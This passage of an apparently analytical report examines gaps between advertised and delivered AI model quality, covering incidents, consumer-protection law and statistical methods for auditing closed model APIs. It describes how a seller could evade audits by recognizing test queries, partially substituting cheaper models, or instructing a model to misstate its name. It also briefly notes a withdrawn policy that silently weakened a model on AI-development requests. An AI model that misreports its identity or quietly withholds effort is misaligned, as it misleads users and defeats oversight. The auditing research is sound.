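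Other companies change which model a name refers to. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls this product drift, as opposed to version drift, where the model stays the same but the seller changes how it runs. In May 2025 Google redirected the dated name of its March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer version. Google announced the change, but it still affected developers who had chosen a dated name to avoid changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found from DeepSeek's release notes that the company used one name, "deepseek-chat", for ten releases in 19 months. These were mostly upgrades, and buyers could follow them by reading the notes.

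The other kinds of gap have been measured less, but they have led to lawsuits. Subscribers to Anthropic's Claude Max plan have sued over how much usage it includes, and iPhone buyers have sued over Siri features that Apple advertised before they were ready.

### How much complaints can prove

In both 2025 and 2026, users noticed problems with Claude before Anthropic could confirm them. Their complaints were good evidence of a problem but not of its cause. For example, many users suspected rationing, while Anthropic attributed the problems to bugs and design choices.

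The basis for the Codex complaints of autumn 2025 was less clear. In the forum post *Codex is rapidly degrading*, one customer reported writing over 300,000 lines of solid code with the tool in August. More than a month later, they couldn't get it to isolate one persistent bug. The tool may have got worse, but a 300,000-line program is also much harder to work on than a new one.

OpenAI assigned a team of engineers to investigate the complaints, and *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that they had found no single large cause. Some older chips gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI stopped using them. More users were also having long sessions, in which Codex periodically replaces the conversation with a summary, and tests confirmed that accuracy fell with each summary. A bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.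 Users had also connected more outside tools to Codex, and Codex did better with simpler setups in OpenAI's tests.

OpenAI was investigating itself, and outsiders can't repeat its tests. Even so, its report includes unflattering details, such as the weaker chips. It also shows how a product can seem to get worse while the model stays the same.

### Flattering benchmark scores

The best-known case of selective presentation is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. When Meta released the model in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That score put Maverick second on the leaderboard, but it came from an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. LMArena later ranked the released version 32nd.

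Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so the score was not simply false. LMArena tightened its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to please voters. Meta denied a separate rumor that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

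*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena let some companies privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the result they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Testing many versions raises the top score even if no version is better than the others. Suppose Larkspur enters 27 identical copies of Max, and luck in the voting shifts each score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest-scoring copy will score about 20 points too high on average. If Larkspur publishes that copy, new votes will gradually remove the bonus, but by then the launch is over. In practice the versions differ, so a company also learns which style voters like, and this advantage lasts.

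Large companies also received more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open models together received 30%. LMArena disputed the charge of unfairness, replying that all companies were welcome to submit more models and that others weren't treated unfairly just because one company chose to test more often.

A score can also mislead when outsiders can't tell which version of a model it came from. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they sell is the one they evaluated. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't match one to the other. None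 of the seven developers with a chatbot disclosed which dated version it was running. One person did the scoring, using only public information, so the study measures disclosure, and a company with poor documents may still be delivering exactly what it tested.

### Deliberate degradation

No published study measures whether a leading AI company secretly lowers quality to save money. The closest, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), tests whether sellers change their models at all. The researchers sent a one-letter message to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave to the first token of its reply. A sudden, lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that the seller has changed something.

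The researchers found 37 such shifts, 34 of them in open models, which many companies run for customers. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints and one on the 14 run by xAI, the maker of Grok. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius, two of the companies running open models, wouldn't give details, and xAI didn't reply.

OpenAI's result agrees with a statement by Ted Sanders, one of its research managers. After OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model, some customers suspected that it had switched to a cheaper version. Sanders wrote in June 2025 that the weights were the same and that OpenAI never silently changes models in its API, except for one whose name ends in "latest" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

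The study can't settle the question for the whole industry. It did not cover Anthropic or Google, or subscriptions such as ChatGPT, where a flat fee gives the seller more reason to cut costs. The method detects changes but doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse, so a shift could also come from a new chip or an improvement. It could also miss shortened replies, because a seller could shorten them without affecting the first token.

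Anthropic's withdrawn policy on Fable 5 is the clearest case of a leading company deliberately weakening a model without telling the user at the time. But the policy applied only to requests about building advanced language models, so it is poor evidence of cost-cutting.

No one has proven that a leading company cut quality to save money, but this is only weak evidence that none has. Users noticed the bugs in Claude within weeks, so a deliberate drop in quality of that size would be hard to hide for long. A drop of one or two percent would be less likely to get the seller caught, and none of these studies could have shown that a company made one to save money.

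## When is such a gap deception or fraud in law?

A gap between advertised and delivered quality isn't illegal in itself, and the same facts can support a claim of deceptive practices without supporting one of fraud.

The table lists the main legal routes in the United States, with California as the example of state law because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. California's three main consumer statutes are the Consumers Legal Remedies Act (CLRA), the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and the False Advertising Law (FAL).

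| Route | Who can use it | What they must prove | What the seller must have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practice, Section 5 of the FTC Act | The FTC | A claim, omission or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice | Nothing |
| CLRA | People who buy for personal or household use | A deceptive practice on the statute's list, reliance on it, and resulting damage | Nothing, for most of the list |
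| UCL | Prosecutors, and anyone who lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Nothing |
| FAL | The same | Untrue or misleading advertising | That the claim was misleading, or enough that it should have realized this |
| Breach of contract or express warranty | The customer | A promise, or a factual claim that became part of the bargain, which the seller didn't keep, and a loss | Nothing |
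| Common-law fraud | Anyone who relied on the statement | A false statement of an important fact, justified reliance and a loss | That it was false, or the seller was reckless about this |
| Wire fraud | Federal prosecutors | A scheme to get money or property through important false claims, using phone or internet | The truth, with intent to defraud |
| Securities fraud | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), prosecutors and investors | An important false or misleading statement connected with trading a security; investors must also prove reliance and loss | Usually that it was false, or the seller was reckless |

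Customers can also sue for negligent misrepresentation, which falls between breach of contract and fraud. They need to show only that the seller had no reasonable ground for believing what it said.

Wire fraud is the hardest kind of case to prove, because prosecutors must establish intent beyond reasonable doubt. But unlike in ordinary fraud, they don't have to show that any customer relied on the lie or suffered a loss from it. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the defendant need not have intended to cause the victim a financial loss. So a seller that lied about which model it was selling couldn't defend itself by showing that the cheaper model was worth the price.

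### Who counts as a reasonable consumer?

The FTC still applies the deception test in its 1983 policy statement (FTC, 1983). Under that test, a claim can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even if most people understand it correctly. The FTC doesn't have to prove actual injury, according to *Federal Trade Commission Advertising Enforcement*, an outline by its staff lawyer Fair (2019).

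A seller isn't responsible for every misunderstanding. The policy statement gives the example of Danish pastry, which a few people may believe comes from Denmark. It also says the FTC judges an advertisement by what its audience knows, so one aimed at doctors has to be clear to doctors. By the same reasoning, a note about effort settings might be clear enough in a manual for programmers but not on a page selling subscriptions to the public.

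The claim must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and generally presumes the same of information about performance, quality or cost. It also takes buyers' preferences as given, so if customers want the largest model, the FTC doesn't have to show that the largest model gives better answers.

California courts use a similar test, asking whether the advertising could mislead a significant portion of the public or of the customers it targets. The Northern District of California's order in *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) notes that courts rarely dismiss a case at the start on this ground, because whether an advertisement deceives is usually a question of fact.

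Courts do reject some customers' readings of a company's promise early in a case. An Apple customer bought a 200-gigabyte storage plan and expected it to be added to the free 5 gigabytes that every user gets. She received 200 in total and sued over the missing 5. In *Bodenburg v. Apple Inc.*, a unanimous appeals court upheld the dismissal of both her contract and her consumer claims (Judge Smith, 2025).

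### Evidence before the claim

Only the seller knows how a closed model runs, and this is a regulator's biggest difficulty with it. The substantiation doctrine largely removes this difficulty. Under the FTC's (1984) policy, anyone who makes an objective claim implies that they have a reasonable basis for it. If they don't, they have deceived buyers about their evidence, which violates Section 5 even if the claim is true.

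The investigation can therefore begin with the seller's files. Suppose the FTC asks Larkspur, the invented company from earlier sections, to support its claim that Max solves 90% of university physics problems. The FTC doesn't need access to the weights, and it doesn't need to run a single physics problem. It asks what tests Larkspur had when it first published the figure, and there are several ways Larkspur could lose:

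- It has no test at all, only an engineer's impression.
- It ran the test a week after the advertisement appeared.
- It tested an unreleased version, or used an effort setting that subscribers don't get.
- The advertisement says "independent tests prove", but Larkspur ran the tests itself.

The last example fails because a seller that mentions a level of proof must have at least that level. If the seller mentions none, the FTC decides how much proof is needed by weighing the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing and what experts consider reasonable. A physics benchmark is cheap to run compared with a drug trial, so Larkspur would have little excuse for skipping it. Sellers also need proof for any implied claims that a reasonable reader would see in the advertisement.

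The FTC has discretion to consider evidence gathered after a claim was made. If a later test shows that the claim was true when made, the FTC will often decide not to sue, or will seek a narrower order. It won't let a company replace bad evidence with entirely new evidence.

The policy predates products that change after launch. A seller repeats a claim every day it leaves the claim on its website, so a test of the launch version arguably stops being a reasonable basis once the seller has quantized the model or lowered its default effort. On this reading, the seller would have to retest after each significant change or remove the claim.

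The substantiation requirement has two limits. It applies only to objective claims, so a seller who stays silent needs no evidence. And private plaintiffs in California must show that a claim was false or misleading, not just that the seller lacked proof. For a closed model, that may require the seller's internal records, which plaintiffs usually get only if the case survives the seller's first motion to dismiss.

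### How sellers defend themselves

**Puffery** is a defense only for praise that ordinary buyers don't take seriously. "Our smartest model ever" could lose this protection if the company publishes it beside a chart that turns it into a claim about test scores. In a snack bar case described in *"Wholesome" not puffery in context, court finds* (Tushnet, 2025), the court treated "what we bake in is as important as what we leave out" as an opinion nobody could measure. But it allowed the legal claim over "wholesome" to proceed because the packaging also showed whole fruit and a whole-grain stamp. The FTC once rejected a puffery defense for a television antenna sold as an "electronic miracle" because the phrase lent weight to the seller's other exaggerations.

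**Small print** can clarify a claim or add minor qualifications, but it rarely helps when it contradicts the claim. According to the FTC's policy statement, accurate text may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline. A seller can also break the law by attracting customers with a false claim, even if it tells them the truth before they pay.

Recent rulings in the western United States have mostly gone against sellers on this point. Tushnet's *Beats plausibly deceived consumers with Android feature claims* describes a case against a headphone maker that advertised an audio feature that didn't work on Android phones. Neither a footnote about compatible devices nor an almost unreadable disclaimer was enough to end the case. *Ninth Circuit Revives Dishwasher Warranty Class Action Against Whirlpool* (Maatman, Riley and Underwood, 2026) reports that an appeals court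 revived a claim over a service plan because the offer letter and the contract, read together, could deceive a reasonable customer. These rulings let the cases continue but don't decide who wins.

**Terms that reserve the right to change the service** are a much better defense in contract than in consumer law. If a customer agreed that Larkspur may change its features at any time, a later change probably breaks no promise. Courts expect a company to use such a power in good faith, but they seldom let that duty override clear terms. The clause doesn't protect a statement that is false when Larkspur makes it, so the company can't advertise Max after replacing it.

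**Lack of reliance** means that the customer never saw the claim or would have bought anyway. It is not a defense against the FTC, but it can defeat a private lawsuit. California courts have weakened this defense in class actions. If every class member was exposed to the same material misrepresentation, the court infers that they all relied on it unless the seller shows otherwise, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4700. Consumers Legal Remedies Act*. This rule fits a statement on the only page where people can subscribe, but not an executive's remark on social media.

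**Forecasts** are deceptive if the speaker doesn't believe them or has no reasonable basis for them, not merely because they don't come true. Investors face an extra obstacle because federal law protects many forecasts that public companies make with meaningful warnings. That protection doesn't cover initial public offerings.

The dispute over Apple's AI features was partly about this distinction. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* reports that Apple placed an "Available Now" banner above several features that it then released over six months. The advertising industry's self-regulatory body found that footnotes didn't adequately qualify the banner. Apple argued in court that it had said from the start that features would arrive over time, that customers buy iPhones for many reasons, and that any damage disappears once the feature arrives. Apple settled without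 admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on these arguments.

### Five claims by one company

Larkspur's website says that every reply comes from Max, but its managers know that a smaller model answers most requests. The FTC would win this case easily if it had the server logs, because the claim is express, factual and false. Subscribers could sue under the CLRA, which forbids misstating the quality or grade of a service, and for breach of contract if the promise was part of their contract. Because the managers know the claim is false, this is also fraud, and potentially wire fraud. If a bug had misdirected the requests and nobody at Larkspur had noticed, the fraud cases would fail, but the FTC and contract cases could still succeed.

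The claim that **Max solves 90% of physics problems** is true at the highest effort setting, but the figure is 78% at the default setting, and only a technical report mentions the difference. The FTC could argue that the website tells subscribers what they will get, while Larkspur's evidence applies only to the highest setting. That argument would probably succeed, and a CLRA claim might too. Fraud is harder to prove. A half-truth can count as a false statement, but subscribers would need evidence that Larkspur knew it was giving the wrong impression. A contract claim is also weak, because a test score describes the product without clearly promising each subscriber a result. The usual warranty statutes cover goods, and access to a model is probably a service. Most of these claims would fail if "at highest effort" appeared beside the figure and subscribers could select that setting.

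Larkspur also advertises that **Max is up and running 99.9% of the time**. In April it is up only 99% of the time, which means about seven hours of downtime instead of 43 minutes. A business customer whose contract guarantees 99.9% needs little more than a log of the outages to prove a breach, although such contracts often limit the remedy to a credit on the next bill. A deception case depends on the longer record. If Max was up 99.95% of the time over the previous year, the claim was true when Larkspur made it, and one bad month doesn't change that. The claim becomes misleading if the outages continue and Larkspur leaves the figure on its website, but nothing here suggests fraud.

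Larkspur's claim of "500 messages a week" is accurate until March 10, when it lowers the limit to 300 and corrects its website the same day. Later subscribers get what the page describes. Someone who paid on March 1 loses messages they expected, but their contract claim probably fails if the terms allow Larkspur to change its limits. In *Kahn*, the judge let subscribers sue over the advertised amount of usage but rejected a claim about limits that Anthropic tightened during billing periods (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*). The case against Larkspur would be much stronger if it had decided on the cut in February and kept selling "500 messages" until March 10. That could be fraud, because Larkspur would have been advertising something it had already decided not to provide.

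The last claim, **"Max books your flights for you"**, describes a tool that exists only as a prototype. Buyers would take the present tense to mean that it works now, so an FTC action and a CLRA suit should both succeed, and a small "coming soon" at the bottom of the page probably wouldn't change that. If Larkspur had instead written "Flight booking arrives in June" and missed the date, customers would have a weak case under consumer law, unless Larkspur's engineers had already told managers that June was impossible. If the managers raised money by telling investors that the tool was finished, the investors could sue for securities fraud. The SEC could act even if no investor had lost money.

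### A silent cut in reasoning effort

The hardest case involves no false statement. Suppose Larkspur has never published an effort level or a test score for Max. It then lowers the default effort by 40% to save computing power. Answers arrive faster, but Max gets a few more hard questions wrong. Larkspur tells nobody, and its terms allow it to change the service.

A contract claim has almost no basis, because Larkspur never promised a level of effort. Fraud normally requires a false statement, and silence counts only when the seller has a duty to speak. California courts sometimes find such a duty when only the seller knows an important fact, which fits Larkspur well. But when the seller has simply stayed silent, courts applying California law have generally also required that the hidden fact concern safety or the product's central function. A subscriber could argue that reasoning is the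 central function of a reasoning model, but Larkspur would reply that Max still reasons, only less.

The FTC can treat silence as deceptive if it leaves buyers with a reasonable but false belief. Against Larkspur, it would have to show that subscribers expect the effort behind a product name to stay the same. The FTC's policy statement describes a complaint against a company that sold unmarked souvenirs in Alaska. The FTC's lawyers argued that buyers would take them for native handicrafts, but the Commission dismissed the complaint because nobody had shown that buyers actually did. The FTC would therefore want a survey of Larkspur's subscribers, and many of them might say they expect AI products to change all the time.

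Private plaintiffs have the same problem. Barnes & Thornburg's *Ninth Circuit Confirms Unreasonable Consumer Expectations Doom Omissions Claims* describes a buyer who complained that a water filter's packaging didn't list the contaminants left in the water. The court applied the reasonable-consumer test to omissions as well as statements, and held that nobody could reasonably expect a cheap filter to reduce every common hazard to below detectable levels.

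The FTC's better option is to call the cut unfair instead of deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The FTC used this reasoning for home insulation, whose quality buyers can't measure themselves. It made sellers test and disclose how well their products hold heat, because without a standard measure buyers couldn't reasonably avoid a bad choice.

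Larkspur's subscribers can't see the setting, so they can hardly avoid the harm. A small harm to many people can count as substantial. If the cut makes Max worth $1 a month less to each of 10 million subscribers, they lose $10 million a month. But the FTC would need evidence for that $1 estimate, and Larkspur would point to faster answers and to the customers it could serve with the freed capacity. For a cut of a few percentage points, the FTC would probably lose or decide not to sue.

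Small additions to the facts would change this. Larkspur would have made a false statement if a support agent told a customer that nothing had changed, or if its website still carried a test score from before the cut. If Larkspur kept the name "Maximum" for a setting after lowering the effort behind it, the name might also imply a promise. A cautious seller can therefore reduce its legal risk by saying less about its product, which leaves buyers with even less information.

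### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law gives this customer a better chance. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) prohibits misleading consumers by action or omission, even unintentionally. A practice is misleading if it deceives, or is likely to deceive, the average consumer and would probably cause them to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The average consumer here means someone reasonably well informed, observant and careful. A true statement can break the rule if its overall presentation deceives.

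An omission breaks the rule when the seller leaves out or obscures information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. The directive also covers decisions after the purchase, such as whether to keep a product. A subscriber who renews Max each month without knowing about the cut is making such a decision. A regulator would still have to show that the missing information mattered enough to change that decision.

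Under the directive, courts and authorities can order a trader to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or inadequate. This resembles the American substantiation rule, but the directive doesn't make the lack of evidence before publication a violation in itself.

The EU's separate Digital Content Directive (2019) covers changes to a service during a contract. The trader may make changes beyond those needed to keep the service as agreed only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason, and it must tell the consumer clearly. If a change harms the consumer's use in more than a minor way, the trader must give reasonable notice and the consumer can usually cancel free of charge. Larkspur's silence would therefore be a problem even though the company never promised a level of effort. The dispute would be over whether a few more wrong answers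 are "minor".

In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the rules based on the EU directive in April 2025 and kept most of their substance. It is stricter about offers that state a product and its price, because leaving out the product's main characteristics is unfair even without proof that this would change anyone's decision. Whether reasoning effort is a main characteristic of a chatbot remains open. The Act also lets the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's consumer regulator, decide that a company broke these rules and fine it, where previously it had to go to court.

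## Can outsiders test what a closed model delivers?

When a company sells access to an open model but delivers something else, outsiders can often tell, because they can download the real model and compare. They can't download a closed model, so although they can show that its answers have changed since an earlier date, they can't yet show that the seller delivers the model it advertises.

Most of these checks are black-box tests, which use only a system's inputs and outputs. A language model's output is partly random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. The tester collects many answers from the service and many reference answers from the advertised model, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same source. The tester can wrongly accuse an honest seller (a false alarm) or clear a dishonest one (a miss). A test's power is its chance of detecting a real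 difference.

### Comparing scores

The simplest test is to run a benchmark at launch and again later. Suppose Larkspur Max solved 80% of a set of problems at launch. Larkspur then quietly sends a tenth of all requests to a small model that solves only 50%, so the overall score falls to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%. By the usual standards, a tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power. The number of questions needed for each version is

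n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ (0.80 − 0.77)²

n = 7.84 × 0.3371 ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 2,940

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the two scores vary by chance, and the last bracket is the gap the tester wants to detect. Because the formula squares the gap, small cuts take many more questions to detect. If Larkspur redirected only 5% of requests, the score would fall to 78.5% and the tester would need about 11,500 questions for each version. Detecting a fall from 90% to 78% would take only about 140.

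Using the same questions both times reduces the number needed, because hard questions are then equally hard for both versions. If 7% of the answers went from right to wrong and 4% went from wrong to right, about 950 questions would be enough to detect the decline. But the tester must have run them before the cut. If the test is repeated every week with a 5% false-alarm risk each time, a model that never changed would still fail two or three times a year.

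Quantization can have a much smaller effect than this. Cai and colleagues found that an 8-bit version of a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 77.84% on MMLU, against 78.17% for the original. Confirming a gap that small would take nearly 250,000 questions per version, by the formula above.

### Comparing the text itself

Text contains more information than a score. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test that needs only text from the service and a copy of the advertised model to produce reference answers. Later researchers have built on the test or tried to defeat it.

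The researchers gave models 25 short passages from Wikipedia and asked them to continue each one, on average ten times. They then took pairs of answers to the same passage and counted the positions at which both had the same token. The test statistic is

difference = average match within the service's answers + average match within the reference answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

If one model wrote all the answers, they match across the two sets about as often as within them, and the difference is close to zero. If instead two answers from the same set match in 12 positions on average, but two from different sets match in only 9, the difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random piles and recalculates the difference. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a difference of 6 or more,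 the tester flags the service.

At that false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their wording). Its power was much lower when they had only rounded the weights from 32 bits to 16. A version that compared characters instead of tokens detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between some closely related models, such as the small and large versions of Llama 3.1.

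Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies sold access to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They treated serving either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as honest and still flagged 11 endpoints. Each audit cost less than a dollar. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed optimizations that could change the models' answers.

A flagged endpoint may perform no worse. On a set of programming tasks, the size of the difference in text explained only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed.

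### How a seller could evade a test

Cai and colleagues examined how a seller could pass such tests, for example by serving a quantized version of the model that might be too similar to the original to detect. They trained programs to tell a model's original answers from those of its 8-bit version, and the programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had used the same kind of program to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

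The seller could also substitute only some of the answers, at random. Cai and colleagues tested this by mixing answers from an 8-bit version of a model with answers from the original. When a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version, Gao's test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest seller. With smaller models, the test detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the 8-bit version, a far lower rate than Gao and colleagues had reported.

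The simplest way for a seller to cheat is to recognize the test. Benchmark questions are public, so a seller can keep a list of them, send those questions to the advertised model and send everything else to a cheaper one. Asking a model for its name is even easier to defeat, because the seller can instruct the model to give a different name.

Some sellers also return the probability the model gave to each token. A tester can detect much smaller changes from these probabilities than from the text, but needs the original weights to know what the probabilities should be, and the seller can stop returning them. In March 2025 OpenAI returned probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens, and Anthropic returned none.

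### Replacing only some of the answers

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a test for partial substitution. The tester repeatedly asks the service for something random, such as a digit or a string of coin flips. Language models are bad at this in characteristic ways. For example, one might choose 7 far too often.

IRIS needs only text from the suspect service, but the tester must first collect random answers from a trusted source of the advertised model and from likely substitutes. A program learns from these samples to spot answers that the advertised model would rarely give. The tester also uses the samples to calculate how many questions the audit needs, and fixes that number before querying the suspect service.

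Suppose half of a substitute model's answers contain a telltale sign that never appears in the advertised model's answers. If the seller replaces 10% of answers, 5% of all answers contain the sign, and the tester needs 59 questions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the seller replaces only 5%, the number doubles to about 119. Substitutes closely related to the advertised model are harder to catch because no single answer identifies them. The tester has to detect a slight shift in the overall pattern of answers, and halving the share replaced then quadruples the number of questions needed, as with benchmark scores.

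The researchers tested IRIS on 17 models by mixing real answers from two models at a time, with the second supplying 30%. With 80 questions per audit, it detected 85% of the mixtures on average and raised false alarms 1.7% of the time. That average excludes 54 of the 272 possible pairings, which involved closely related models or advertised models with no distinctive patterns in their answers. If IRIS missed all of those, its average would be 68%. A seller who wanted to save money unnoticed would have good reason to substitute a closely related model.

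Sellers could also train a weak model to imitate a stronger one's habits, which other researchers have shown is possible. IRIS is designed to ignore changes in reasoning effort, on the grounds that they earn a seller nothing extra under per-token billing. But under a flat subscription, reducing effort does increase the seller's profit, so a test like this would miss one of the cuts subscribers have most reason to worry about.

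IRIS also detected differences that may be innocent. It distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of companies running the same open model, which the researchers attributed to quantization and differences in low-level software.

### When honest settings look like cheating

An honest seller can run the advertised model in many ways. It chooses the temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is, and may add a penalty for repetition or its own system prompt. Each choice changes the text, so a tester who has only one reference setup may mistake the advertised model for a different one.

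Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from the idea that an honest setting shifts all the answers a little, whereas partial substitution makes a few of them very unusual. Their test, also called API-TAIL, works in four steps:

1. The tester sends 200 ordinary requests and collects one answer to each.
2. Using a copy of the advertised model, the tester calculates how improbable each answer's tokens are, or its "surprise".
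3. The tester finds the temperature at which the answers as a whole are about as surprising as they should be. This removes most of the shift that honest settings cause.
4. The tester counts the answers that are still far too surprising, and compares the count with what honest setups produce.

The score for each answer is

z = (surprise of the answer − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

An answer counts as unusual if its z is above 3. The researchers set the limit on unusual answers by running the advertised model themselves in 16 to 19 honest setups and taking the highest count that any of them would normally reach. For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, the limit was five unusual answers in 200.

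On 26 real endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on one chip. The researchers also adapted Gao's test to allow for the same range of honest settings, but the adapted test caught none of the short-answer mixtures in which a tenth of the answers came from another model.

API-TAIL's own power depends greatly on the substitute. The table gives its results for long answers from a service that claims to run Qwen3.8-27B, using 200 requests:

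| Substitute | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row is the most worrying, because a seller could easily keep an old release running and answer some requests with it. Doubling the number of requests to 400 didn't help. The previous row is for the same old release on another company's servers, so whether a tester catches a substitute can depend even on how the seller runs it.

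The test also depends on a good list of honest setups. When Mei and colleagues removed repetition and similar penalties from the list, they flagged the developer's own service in 26.9% of short-answer audits. A company that openly adds its own system prompt may well be running the model it names, but they also flagged it in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones.

### No trusted copy

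All these tests need reference answers from a source the tester trusts, and API-TAIL also needs the weights. For a closed model, the only source is the company under test. Zhang and colleagues could audit shadow APIs against the model makers' official services, but outsiders have no trusted reference for testing the official services.

A tester can instead compare a service with its own past behavior, as Chauvin and colleagues did using token probabilities in the four-month study described earlier. The method is extremely sensitive and would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at the prices of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. But when they tried endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, only 23% of the working ones returned the probabilities.

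*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a way to detect changes to a model from its text output alone. The tester sets the temperature as low as possible, so that the model nearly always outputs the most likely token, and searches for prompts where two candidates for the first token are almost equally likely. Given such a prompt, the model sometimes starts with one token and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that the model starts with the same token every time.

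The researchers monitored 53 endpoints this way for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, a company that runs open models for customers, which had redirected the name of an older Mistral model to an entirely different model. The method failed on two other endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, so the tester couldn't see the first token. Many leading closed models also hide their reasoning.

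Neither method shows whether a change made the answers better or worse. If the seller delivered less than it advertised from the first day, later comparisons won't reveal the shortfall.

The seller may also recognize the tester, since few ordinary customers send the letter "x" every hour or ask for 80 random digits. It could then give those requests, or that whole account, the full model. Chauvin and colleagues reply that faked responses could leave inconsistencies elsewhere, and that exposure would hurt the seller's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Testers can also be harder to spot if they send natural requests from ordinary accounts, as API-TAIL allows.

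A seller can hinder outside testing without intending to. In September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that OpenAI had stopped accepting requests for a single token from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter and now required at least 16, though it still accepted single-token requests on its own API. Whatever the reason, the change raised the cost of cheap monitoring through OpenRouter.

### What sellers could do to make their claims checkable

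Offering **dated model versions** is the easiest step. Customers can expect the model behind a name such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" to stay the same, so testers have a fixed version to test and the company has less excuse for changing it silently. But a dated name may not cover the system prompt, the reasoning effort or the software around the model. It also does little for subscribers if the chatbot doesn't show which dated version is answering.

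**Retained snapshots** would give investigators the reference copy they lack. At launch, the seller would store the model's weights with the software and settings used to run them, ideally with an outside party so that the seller couldn't alter them later. If customers complained six months later, an investigator could run the same requests on the snapshot and the current service. The snapshot should include the software because Pape and colleagues found that identical weights can score differently when run on different programs.

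**Signed logs** would record the model version, precision, effort setting and number of tokens for each request. The seller's server would digitally sign each entry and regularly publish a short code calculated from all the entries. If the seller later changed an entry, the code would no longer match, so it could not rewrite its records unnoticed. It could still write a false entry when the request was first logged.

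A zero-knowledge proof could in principle solve that problem by showing that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. Chauvin and colleagues cite a system that takes several minutes to produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is far too slow for a chatbot.

**Trusted hardware** is more practical. Some recent chips have a sealed area that even their operator can't read or alter. When the seller loads a model there, the chip calculates a code from the software and the model's weights, then signs the code. Customers can then check that it matches the one the seller published for that model.

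Cai and colleagues measured how much the sealed area slowed a small Llama model on one chip. It reduced tokens per second by about 3% with 64 requests at a time and by about 15% with a single request. A busy seller would therefore lose little capacity, though customers would wait slightly longer for an answer to begin.

This requires customers to trust the chipmaker instead of the seller, and it works only if the seller agrees to it. For a closed model, customers can use the code to confirm that the same weights are running today as yesterday, but not that those weights earned the advertised score. Someone trustworthy would have to test the model once and link the result to its code. The protection covers only what runs inside the sealed area, so a seller could send some requests elsewhere unless customers checked the code for every answer.

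### Inspection from inside

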